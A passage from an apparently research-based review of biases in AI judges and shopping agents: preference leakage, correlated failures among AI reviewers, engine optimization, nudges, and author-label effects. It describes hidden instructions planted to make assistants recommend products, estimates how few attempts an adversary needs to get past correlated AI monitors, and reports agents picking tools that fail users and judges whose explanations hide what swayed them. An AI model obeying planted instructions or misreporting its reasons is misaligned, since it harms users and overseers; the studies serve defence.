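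This is weak evidence against family favor. The estimate rests on two of the 25 cells in each grid, and Żatuchin acknowledges that the test has almost no power. One of the two film cells is GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's summaries, the least stable pairing in the data. The two models also differ in size and generation, which might hide a shared preference. Even a perfect measurement of this pair would be of little use for predicting how other developers' models behave, because the lift for Llama was less than half the lift for Gemma, and two Gemini judges in the German study leaned in opposite directions.

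Tan and colleagues had models choose between retrieved passages and machine-written ones, and their results point the other way. Across the two model families they included, the preference for machine-written passages was 16 points higher when the passages came from the chooser's own family. But the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17), and related models may share the beliefs that the passages repeat. Żatuchin recommends adding models, ideally several per developer, which would help such a test far more than adding trials.

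### Tastes that pass through training data

A judge may also favor another company's model if that model learned from the judge's writing. Developers routinely train small models on text from large ones because it is cheaper than paying people to write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects grading. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the Mistral copies against each other.

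Li and colleagues' score measures how much better a student does when judged by its own teacher than on average under both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, and 40% of the time when Gemini is. Its average is 50%, so it gains (60 − 50)/50, or 20%, from having its teacher as judge. Gemini's student gains the same, so the score is 20%. They measured the score while varying how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

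| How the judge relates to the writer of the training data | Score |
| --- | --- |
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| They share a developer but not a series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Judges favored a student of their student nearly as much as a direct student. The favor was much weaker between models that shared only a company. As judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 largely agreed about each other's students, with a score of about zero, so a model's company is a poor guide to which models share its preferences.

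The judges weren't recognizing their students, since they did about as well as guessing or worse when asked to pick out their own student's response. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified a response's teacher 82% of the time. After another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. The judges seem to reward habits of presentation that students pick up along with the content. An adversary could presumably acquire the same habits by training on a defender's published output, though Li and colleagues measured grading, not persuasion.

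Training data may also carry traits that nobody can see in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, although the data never mentioned them. They saw this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. If the effect is real and general, related models can influence each other through data that a human reviewer would consider harmless.

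It is unclear how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. According to the paper, researchers have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in small versions of Qwen and Gemma. The OpenAI results are the hardest to check because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' copies of its models. A fondness for cats is also very different from a fondness for the teacher model. Subliminal learning could spread favor toward related models, but these experiments didn't test whether it does.

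### When every reviewer runs on the same model

Related models also tend to fail in the same cases, which may matter more to a defender than their favor toward each other. Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied it among employers, who can end up worse off by sharing an algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied applicants, who may be rejected by every employer if all of them screen with one model, an outcome called *systemic exclusion*. However, Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg, who argue that applicants may gain on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

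Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms rank applicants identically, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each rank them at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, get no interview. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of them were probably weak applicants whom careful firms would all have rejected, but a mix of models still behaves quite differently from a set of independent reviewers.

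A defender faces the same problem with arguments. Suppose three AI reviewers check every message that asks a company's agent to do something unusual, and a bad message gets through only if all three miss it. Each misses 10% of bad messages. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of cases. If they are copies that always agree, they all miss it 10% of the time, and two of them are useless. If they act as one on half of the messages and independently on the rest, the rate is

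0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 5%.

Three reviewers that are independent only half the time carry half the risk of three copies of one model, but fifty times the risk of three independent reviewers.

In this model, the chance c that the reviewers act as one is also the correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes. Two reviewers both miss a message with probability 0.1c + 0.01(1 − c), and subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 0.09 gives the correlation, c. Measured correlations can therefore be used as values of c. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports them for nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports one for separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions.

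| Reviewers | Correlation | All three miss | Average number of bad messages until one gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Models from different developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.0% | 25 |
| Models from the same developer (Kohli) | 0.44 | 4.4% | 23 |
| The half-and-half example | 0.50 | 5% | 20 |
| Runs of one model (forecasting) | 0.68 | 6.8% | 15 |
| Always identical | 1 | 10% | 10 |

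The table is an illustration, because its figures come from tasks other than spotting manipulation and real reviewers don't switch neatly between acting as one and acting independently. Its last column matters most when an adversary can keep trying. The adversary needs about a thousand different messages to get past three independent reviewers, which someone would probably notice, but about 25 to get past three models from different developers.

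The gap between different developers and the same developer is strikingly small. In Kohli's panel the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Kohli converts the average correlation φ among k judges into an effective number of independent votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which for the nine judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left 1.9. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. By the same formula, ten copies of one model on the forecasting questions were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and their combined forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone.

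Models from the same developer make somewhat more similar mistakes. Among 349 open models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from one company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, on a base of roughly 40%. A shared architecture added about 8 more points. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even across companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Part of the reason may be that better models get mostly hard questions wrong. Their developers also train them on much of the same internet data.

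Some figures overstate how similar different models' judgments are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. But a forecasting error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. When an unlikely event occurs, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even careful, independent forecasters would show a high correlation by this measure.

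### What mixing vendors fixes

Suppose a judge's score for a text is the sum of the text's quality, an amount t that every model adds for machine-written prose, and an amount f that a judge adds only for its own family. If a panel has one judge from each of four families and rates one text from each family, every text gets f from exactly one judge. This adds f/4 to each text's average, so the favor cancels out. If only one of the texts shares a family with a judge on the panel, it keeps an advantage of f/4, or about 1.7 points using Awuni and colleagues' average lift of 6.7. The balance of the panel matters because they found that the outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates.

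Averaging the four judges' scores does not reduce t, because every judge adds it to machine-written text and none adds it to text written by a person. The five selectors in the product experiment came from four developers, yet all of them strongly preferred GPT-4's descriptions to the sellers' own. A majority vote among them would have chosen the machine-written description even more reliably than most of them did alone. If an adversary's advantage comes from writing like a machine, or from an argument that fools models generally, the defender does not reduce it by adding a model from another developer.

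Getting more independence probably requires a different kind of reviewer, such as humans. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same questions were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. A company choosing reviewers can also run each candidate model on messages it knows to be bad and keep the models whose misses overlap least, regardless of who developed them.

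## Writing to win over model readers and shopping agents

Models from different developers share many preferences, so a seller who learns what one model prefers also learns a good deal about the others. A kettle maker whose customers shop through AI assistants might rewrite her listing to state the kettle's capacity and warranty, which helps any reader. She might test fifty truthful wordings on an assistant and keep the one it picks most often, whether or not people find it clearer. Or she might add a line that customers can't see, telling the assistant to recommend her kettle.

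Clear copy, tuned copy and hidden instructions all reach the assistant as text on a page, so people easily confuse them. Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, are an attack and don't depend on the assistant's preferences. Tuned copy is harder to classify. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) proposes judging a rewrite by whether it is truthful, preserves the original meaning, is disclosed and contains no hidden instructions, not only by whether the writer wanted more attention. The kettle maker's fifty wordings could pass that test and still cost her customers money, if they lead the assistant to pick her kettle over a cheaper or better one.

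### Generative engine optimization

Search engine optimization aims to make a web page rank higher in a list of links. Services such as Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity instead retrieve pages and have a language model write an answer from them. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms *generative engines* for these systems and *generative engine optimization* (GEO) for rewriting content so that it features more in their answers.

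GPT-3.5 wrote answers to 10,000 queries, using the top five Google results for each. One of the five pages was then rewritten in one of nine ways, and the results were compared. The main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier words counting for more. The average page started at 19.3%, and the most effective rewrite, which added quotations, raised this to 27.2%. Martinez traces the paper's widely repeated claim of gains "up to 40%" mainly to this relative gain of 41%.

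Marketers often present the 40% as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment can't support that, because the rewritten page was already among the five given to the model, and nobody measured clicks or sales. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. When pages added citations, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%.

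A real engine has to find a page before it can cite it. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most tests skip this step by giving the engine a fixed set of pages. Martinez adds that rewrites meant to attract citations can make a page harder to retrieve. Suppose an engine retrieves a page half the time and cites it in 20% of those cases, for an overall citation rate of 10%. A rewrite that raises the 20% to 28% but lowers retrieval from 50% to 35% lowers the overall rate to 9.8%.

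After reviewing 45 studies, Martinez concludes that rewriting a page an engine has already retrieved can change how much the engine uses it. None of the techniques had a stable effect over time and across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next.

### Tastes that engines share

To tune copy, a seller has to know the engine's preferences. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated the search for them in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. For each query, they took the two pages that differed most in visibility and had a language model explain the difference. They used further prompts to condense the explanations, merge them into candidate rules and remove the unreliable ones. A model then rewrote pages to follow the remaining rules.

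The tests covered engines built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, with general, research and shopping queries. The rewrites raised visibility by 36% on average, and the engines' answers stayed about as good. The rules come from a model's guesses about why the engines prefer some content, so a rule may name something that only correlates with the real cause. The gains from rewriting are better evidence that the rules capture something about the engines' preferences.

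Wu and colleagues found that preferences varied by subject area and that each engine had some rules of its own. Rules learned for a specific engine consistently worked better than a common set. But *E-GEO* (2025), a test of product listings, describes a single rewriting strategy that worked across five engines. This fits the earlier finding that models share a preference for machine-written pitches but show little extra preference for their own. Sellers, and anyone else who wants to influence many assistants at once, can probably get much of the benefit from one text.

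### A mock store with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures purchases in a mock online store rather than visibility in an answer. In the October 2025 version, the store shows eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The eight categories range from toothpaste to washing machines, and the listings come from Amazon. An agent looks at a screenshot and buys one product for a typical person with no stated requirements. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in detail.

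They first checked whether the agents could spot an obviously better deal. When the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one 9% of the time, while Claude and Gemini rarely did. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 higher, Claude missed the better-rated one 29% of the time, GPT-4.1 missed it 15% of the time and Gemini never did.

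In the main experiment, the researchers created 500 random versions of the page per category. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a *conditional logit* model, which gives each product j a score Uⱼ and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

The score adds up the effects of position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. For Claude, being in the top row instead of the bottom row adds an estimated 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^1.224, or about 3.4. A product with a 10% chance in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9. Moving it to the top row raises the odds to 3.4 to 9, a chance of about 27%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, starting from a 10% chance.

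| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three agents favored the top row but differed on columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. With Claude or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini, the same seller could raise the price by about 17%.

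At a given position, the "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen. Buying an advertisement could still help, because it usually also moves the product to a better position, which raises its chances by more than the tag lowers them.

Position and tags also mattered when the agents received a plain text list, so these preferences aren't a side effect of reading screenshots. They can also change when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had tuned her listing to the preview would have had to tune it again.

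### Rewriting one description

Allouah and colleagues then tested whether a seller could exploit the agents' preferences. In each category, they ran 200 baseline trials, shuffling the products' positions each time, and recorded how often the buying agent chose each product. They randomly picked one product that had made some sales and asked a second model, such as GPT-4.1, to improve its description. They gave this seller model the screenshot, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffles, so any change in share beyond chance was due to the description.

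| Buying agent | Average change in market share | Categories with a significant gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | Phone covers +9.0, toilet paper +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepads +21.8, office lamps +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | Phone covers +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

The change wasn't statistically significant in the other 18 of the 24 combinations of agent and category. If each average weights the eight categories equally, the change in the six remaining categories averaged −0.5 points for Claude, +1.2 for GPT-4.1 and +1.0 for Gemini. So most of the benefit came from a few large gains, and a seller couldn't count on getting one.

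However, the test could have missed smaller gains. If a product starts with a 20% share, the difference between two sets of 200 independent trials has a standard error of about four points, so only a change of about eight points or more would be statistically significant. The smallest significant gain was 9.0 points.

The experiment also can't show why the new descriptions worked. The seller model may have emphasized features that buyers care about, written in a style that other models prefer, or responded to its rivals' sales figures. The results show that wording affects what agents buy, but testing whether machine-written wording has an advantage would require a comparison with a human copywriter given the same information.

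### Nudges, and what they are worth

A *nudge* steers a choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two products on a simulated shopping site. In some trials, they added a sentence under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller. For comparison, 30 people judged the same pairs.

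The added sentence made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product. The increase was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for GPT-5, and a few models showed no clear effect. Ratings affected most models' choices far more than people's. A higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 62 points with GPT-5 but by only 5 with people, and the effect on people could be due to chance.

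When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the added sentence made GPT-5 53 points more likely to choose the product. Cherep and colleagues think the models choose by rating first and then by price, so sales language has the most influence when both are equal. They didn't test the equal-price version on people, so there is no human result to compare with the 53 points.

Choice rates are a poor measure of strong influences because they can't exceed 100%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures influence in money. The researchers took two similar products at the same price, added a sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest price premium at which the agent chooses the product no more than half the time. A strong best-seller claim had a price-equivalent of 12.9% with GPT-4o.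 If two similar pairs of headphones each cost $100, the model would choose the pair with the claim more than half the time until its price reached about $113.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the best-seller claim every time. It almost always chose a product whose listing had one extra neutral sentence, but stopped choosing it once it cost about 2% more. Testing only at equal prices would have made the two sentences look equally effective.

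| Model | Best-seller claim | Relevant expert endorsement | Favorable wording of the same fact | Claim of low stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

Paying more because of a best-seller claim isn't necessarily a mistake, since popularity is some evidence of quality. The wording test is better evidence of a bias. GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3% higher when the listing stated that nine out of ten buyers keep the product than when it stated that one in ten returns it, although the two statements mean the same thing.

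A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. Given two identical products, one priced 10% higher, GPT-4o mini still picked the more expensive one 35% of the time. This weak sensitivity to price inflates its figures relative to GPT-4o's. The estimates come from six pairs of headphones, and the exact values moved by several points when the researchers reworded the request.

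In the closest test to the kettle maker's fifty wordings, Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one description, all with the same facts and sales claims. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, so on a $100 product the best wording would have been worth nearly $6 more than the worst. That is a meaningful sum for a seller, but choosing a stronger claim had a larger effect.

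### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

A user who pays a few dollars more for a good pair of headphones loses little. To test for worse losses, researchers have to offer an agent something that can't meet its user's needs. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) did this with tools, such as a weather service or an email sender. Agents often find tools in a *registry*, a directory where providers describe their own tools.

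In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two tools for a user's request. Wang added praise to one tool's description, such as calling it "world-class", but no claim that an agent could check. Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable technical specification did no better than a single superlative. On subjects Wang had held back until the analysis was fixed, the four kinds of praise still added 35 and 31 points.

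He then praised tools that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, praise led nano to choose it 51% of the time instead of 16%, and mini 21% instead of 0%. In the worst case, the request involved a 300-megabyte file, and nano chose a tool limited to 5 megabytes over one that handled 2 gigabytes. It did so 50% of the time without praise and 80% with it.

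These models are small, and Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. He also calls the results provisional, because independent raters hadn't finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims. Mini never chose the incapable tool in the held-back subjects. Still, this is direct evidence that sales language can lead an agent to a tool that fails its user. The praise doesn't have to be AI-generated, since people can write it too.

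### The gate tax and the closed market

If machine-written copy sells better to agents, sellers have to pay for AI writing tools to compete. Laurito and colleagues warn about this cost, which they call a *gate tax*, and their experiments suggest how large it could get if buyers let models like the ones tested choose for them.

Wang's model of why tool providers use praise supplies the arithmetic. Suppose two sellers split a market evenly, and one can adopt a style that wins a share s against a plain rival. Adopting it first moves the seller from ½ to s. If the rival has already adopted it, following suit moves the seller from 1 − s back to ½. In both cases, the gain as a fraction of the seller's fair share is

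(s − ½) / ½ = 2s − 1.

A seller gains by adopting the style whenever it costs less than the extra traffic is worth. By Wang's estimates, the limit on that cost is 92% of a provider's fair share of traffic for nano and 82% for mini. The selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the sellers' own 89% of the time, which puts the limit at 2 × 0.89 − 1, or 78%. This is a ceiling on what a seller would rationally pay, because it assumes that every buyer uses one of those selectors and that the two products are otherwise the same.

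Access to a model usually costs far less than that, so the tax may look trivial. But Laurito and colleagues stress that price isn't the only barrier, because people also need to know that the tools exist and how to use them. Holdouts could lose a lot. If ten sellers compete and each machine-written listing has eight times the odds of a plain one, the last seller without a model gets 1/(1 + 9 × 8), or about 1.4% of sales instead of 10%. (This assumes that preferences between pairs extend to larger markets, which the study didn't test.)

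Using an older model to write product descriptions might not be enough. The selectors preferred GPT-4's descriptions to the sellers' own far more often than they preferred GPT-3.5's to the sellers' own. Laurito and colleagues add that the need to pay for a model harms even the sellers who do, since they spend money to correct someone else's error.

In the closed-market scenario, only AI agents and their owners have the best models, and other sellers can't buy access to them. Laurito and colleagues expect several effects to widen the resulting gap between agents and people. People would lose contacts as well as sales, since agents that trade together form networks that exclude others. The gap could also give buyers a reason to discriminate further. If the bias had given agent-run firms longer track records, an unbiased buyer might reasonably prefer them.

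Laurito and colleagues note that agents might segregate themselves even without this bias. The experiments support one assumption of the scenario, that models prefer machine-written product pitches. They don't show that agents would keep that preference after trading with each other and seeing which purchases turned out well.

### When every seller optimizes

If every seller adopts the same style, market shares return to where they started and every seller has lost what it spent on the change. Wang describes this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Martinez similarly concludes that competition can erode an individual page's gains in generative engines.

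Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Vacuum* that the best way to rewrite a page changes as more of its competitors are optimized. They trained a model to read the competing pages and propose a combination of rewriting strategies. If sellers adopt such tools, each would have to keep reacting to the others, and the gate tax would become a recurring cost.

Hidden instructions and other crafted attacks can do more damage. Buecheler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, in which AI search assistants recommended every product less often as more sellers used such attacks.

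Customers can lose even when sellers' shares return to normal. If praise works as well as a checkable specification, providers have little reason to supply the specification, and descriptions gradually become less informative. Wang compares this risk to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Copy that models prefer may also be worse for people. The research assistants in Laurito and colleagues' experiment preferred the sellers' product descriptions to the machine-written ones, and some customers will still want to read a listing themselves.

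Optimization could also give more power to whoever controls the order of the list. When Wang's two tools had identical descriptions, both models chose the first one about 72 percentage points more often than the second. When one of the tools covered the wrong region or language, order didn't affect nano's choice. So if optimization makes listings more alike, agents may rely more on position, and the store or registry could sell the top places. Buecheler and colleagues found that when nothing else separated the products, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the most price-sensitive models and 14% for GPT-4o mini.

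### Defenses

Researchers have tested three main kinds of defense: instructing the agent, labeling promotional content, and changing what the agent reads.

| Defense | Models tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to ignore position (Allouah and colleagues) | 3 | The top of the page kept its advantage |
| Statement that the user distrusts expert recommendations (Cherep and colleagues) | 6 | The effect of nudges nearly disappeared |
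| Warning that some tools are commercial partners (Wang) | 5 | Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded, by 12 points |
| "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool (Wang) | 5 | The tool's share fell by 26 to 34 points in four models and 3 in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Capabilities listed as fields, with no sales text (Wang) | 2 | Correct choices rose from 49% to 88% for nano and by 11 points for mini |

Instructions work best when they tell the agent what the user wants. The statement about expert recommendations nearly eliminated the nudges' effect, but the opposite statement, that the user values experts, made the agents follow the nudges almost always. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches, because a stated preference tends to suppress everything else. A user on a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one is much better. When Allouah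 and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents paid more attention to price and less to the "Overall Pick" tag, but they still showed some position bias.

An instruction can also discourage sellers from cheating. In the *E-GEO* experiments, adding an instruction to flag questionable content to the engine's prompt put overt manipulation at a disadvantage, and the automated search for better copy moved toward ordinary prose. This discourages false or pushy claims, but probably not truthful copy tailored to the engine's preferences, which contains nothing to flag.

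A "Sponsored" label substantially reduces the effect of sales language, but in Wang's test most models still favored the promoted tool. Someone also has to identify a promotion before it can be labeled. Registry operators know which providers have paid for placement, but they can't easily tell which descriptions were tuned to a model.

Replacing descriptions with structured fields avoids that problem by giving every provider the same format. For nano, most of the improvement came from the format, which made praise less effective. With ordinary prose and no praise, nano already made the right choice 84% of the time. For mini, the format alone made no clear difference, and the improvement came from removing the sales text. Fields reduced nano's position bias on these tasks from 71 points to 20. Wang recommends that registries also randomize the order of their listings.

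Fields should also weaken the general preference for machine-written text because they contain little prose, but nobody has tested this directly. They are less useful for things that a list of specifications can't describe well, such as a film or a research paper. They help only if their contents are true. Fields keep a provider from calling a tool "world-class" but not from entering a false file limit, and Wang didn't test any way to check the entries.

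## What a stated author does to a model's judgment

In Wang's experiments, a "Sponsored" label made most models less likely to choose a tool. A statement about who wrote a text can similarly shift a model's judgment. An adversary can choose the style and the stated author separately, for example by having a chatbot write in its usual prose and sign as a doctor.

Experiments on this label effect often use false labels, so the true author's skill can't explain the result.

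### "Your own selection"

In the blind half of their experiment, Chae and colleagues found little sign that models favor their own choices of story ingredients. They then added labels. For each of ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same without labels. Seeing one selection at a time, the judge rated each three times as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model".

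| Who made the selection | Average score labeled "your own selection" | Average score labeled "another language model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the true maker made no detectable difference. The label's effect was largest for originality (0.53) and dimensionality (0.57), which is the degree to which the ingredients give each other meaning. It was only 0.29 for coherence, perhaps because a judge can check a list for contradictions regardless of who chose it.

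Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection" and lower scores under "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, by 0.28 and 0.44, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label, by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. Across all ten judges, the "own" label added an average of 0.15 and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two labels.

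The penalty is hard to interpret because the label "another language model" means both that someone else made the selection and that a machine made it. No label named a human, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the penalty.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, all first rewritten in one style by a model that wasn't a judge. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, a much smaller effect relative to the scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

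Such labels occur in practice when a developer has a model revise its own drafts. An adversary who could insert text into an agent's notes might get the same benefit, though Chae and colleagues didn't test that.

### Brand names

Labels that name a particular model can also affect a judge's preferences. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf et al., 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged each other's blog posts with no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. Posts tended to do better when labeled as Claude's and worse when labeled as Gemini's. Claude's posts received 60% of preferences when labeled correctly and 18.48% when labeled as Gemini's. Gemini gave 60.7% of its preferences to ChatGPT's posts when they were labeled as Claude's.

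That last result looks like an effect of reputation, since Gemini would not favor the Claude name out of self-preference. The size of the drop for Claude's posts is harder to interpret because ChatGPT's posts carried the Claude label in the same condition, so Claude's posts lost a helpful name and a rival's posts gained it. Gemini's posts were also unpopular without labels, getting only 7% to 12% of preferences from the other judges, so the name can't be the only reason they did poorly.

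### Experts, humans, machines and unknown sources

Other experiments tell the model what type of author wrote each text. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a sentence stating that its author was a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, and the experiment then swapped the two sentences between the texts. People had written all the texts, so the judges couldn't have been reacting to machine-written prose.

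When GPT-4o compared two stories, it chose the first 78% of the time if that story had the human label and the second had the model label. After the swap, it chose the first 62% of the time. The researchers report the difference, 16 points, as the *verdict shift*. The human-labeled story won 78% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, an average of 58%. In general,

share for the favored label = 0.5 + shift / 2,

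which makes a shift comparable with the shares in the product experiments.

From these shifts, the researchers derive the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The order of the last three rests on twelve comparisons, all in the same direction, but some of the shifts are tiny. A shift of four points means a net change of four verdicts in 100. The expert's first place rests only on GPT-4o's judgments of the everyday answers, where the expert label beat the unknown label by 18 points and the human label beat the unknown label by 7. The researchers never paired an expert with a human. A simple dislike of machines would not explain why the unknown source ranked below the language model, since an unknown author might be a person.

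*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six judges and more kinds of labels. The table shows how verdicts on stories shifted.

| Judge | Human over language model | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
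| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

Every judge favored texts labeled as human-written, but on average this label had less effect than a date or a mention of education. The preference for human authors may therefore be part of a wider tendency to treat statements about a text as clues to its quality. Gender labels had almost no effect, so the tendency doesn't extend to every kind of statement.

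The judges also had to explain their verdicts. They mentioned the human or model label in at most 2% of explanations and cited clarity or style instead. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor guide to whether a label influenced it. Conversely, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers, yet its choices barely changed with that label.

### Why favor for human labels fits favor for machine prose

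Models can trust AI-written answers more than human-written ones and also trust answers more when they are labelled as human. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both the actual author and the label. They took 150 health questions with answers by human professionals, had GPT-4o write a second answer to each, and labelled every answer either "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". Eight models rated how far they trusted each answer. All eight gave higher ratings both to the answers GPT-4o had written and to answers with the human label, though not every label difference was statistically significant.

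Forty people rated a sample of the same material on the same five-point scale, and their average ratings show how the two effects combine.

| Answer written by | Labeled as human | Labeled as AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Changing the writer from a person to GPT-4o raises the score by 0.25 or 0.22, depending on the label. Changing the label from AI to human raises it by 0.11 or 0.14, depending on the writer. The two effects are nearly independent, so GPT-4o's text scores highest when it is labeled as human. When both labels are accurate, GPT-4o's answer still scores higher than the person's, 3.78 to 3.67. Sun and El Ali (2025) reported the same two preferences from an eye-tracking study that also had 40 participants.

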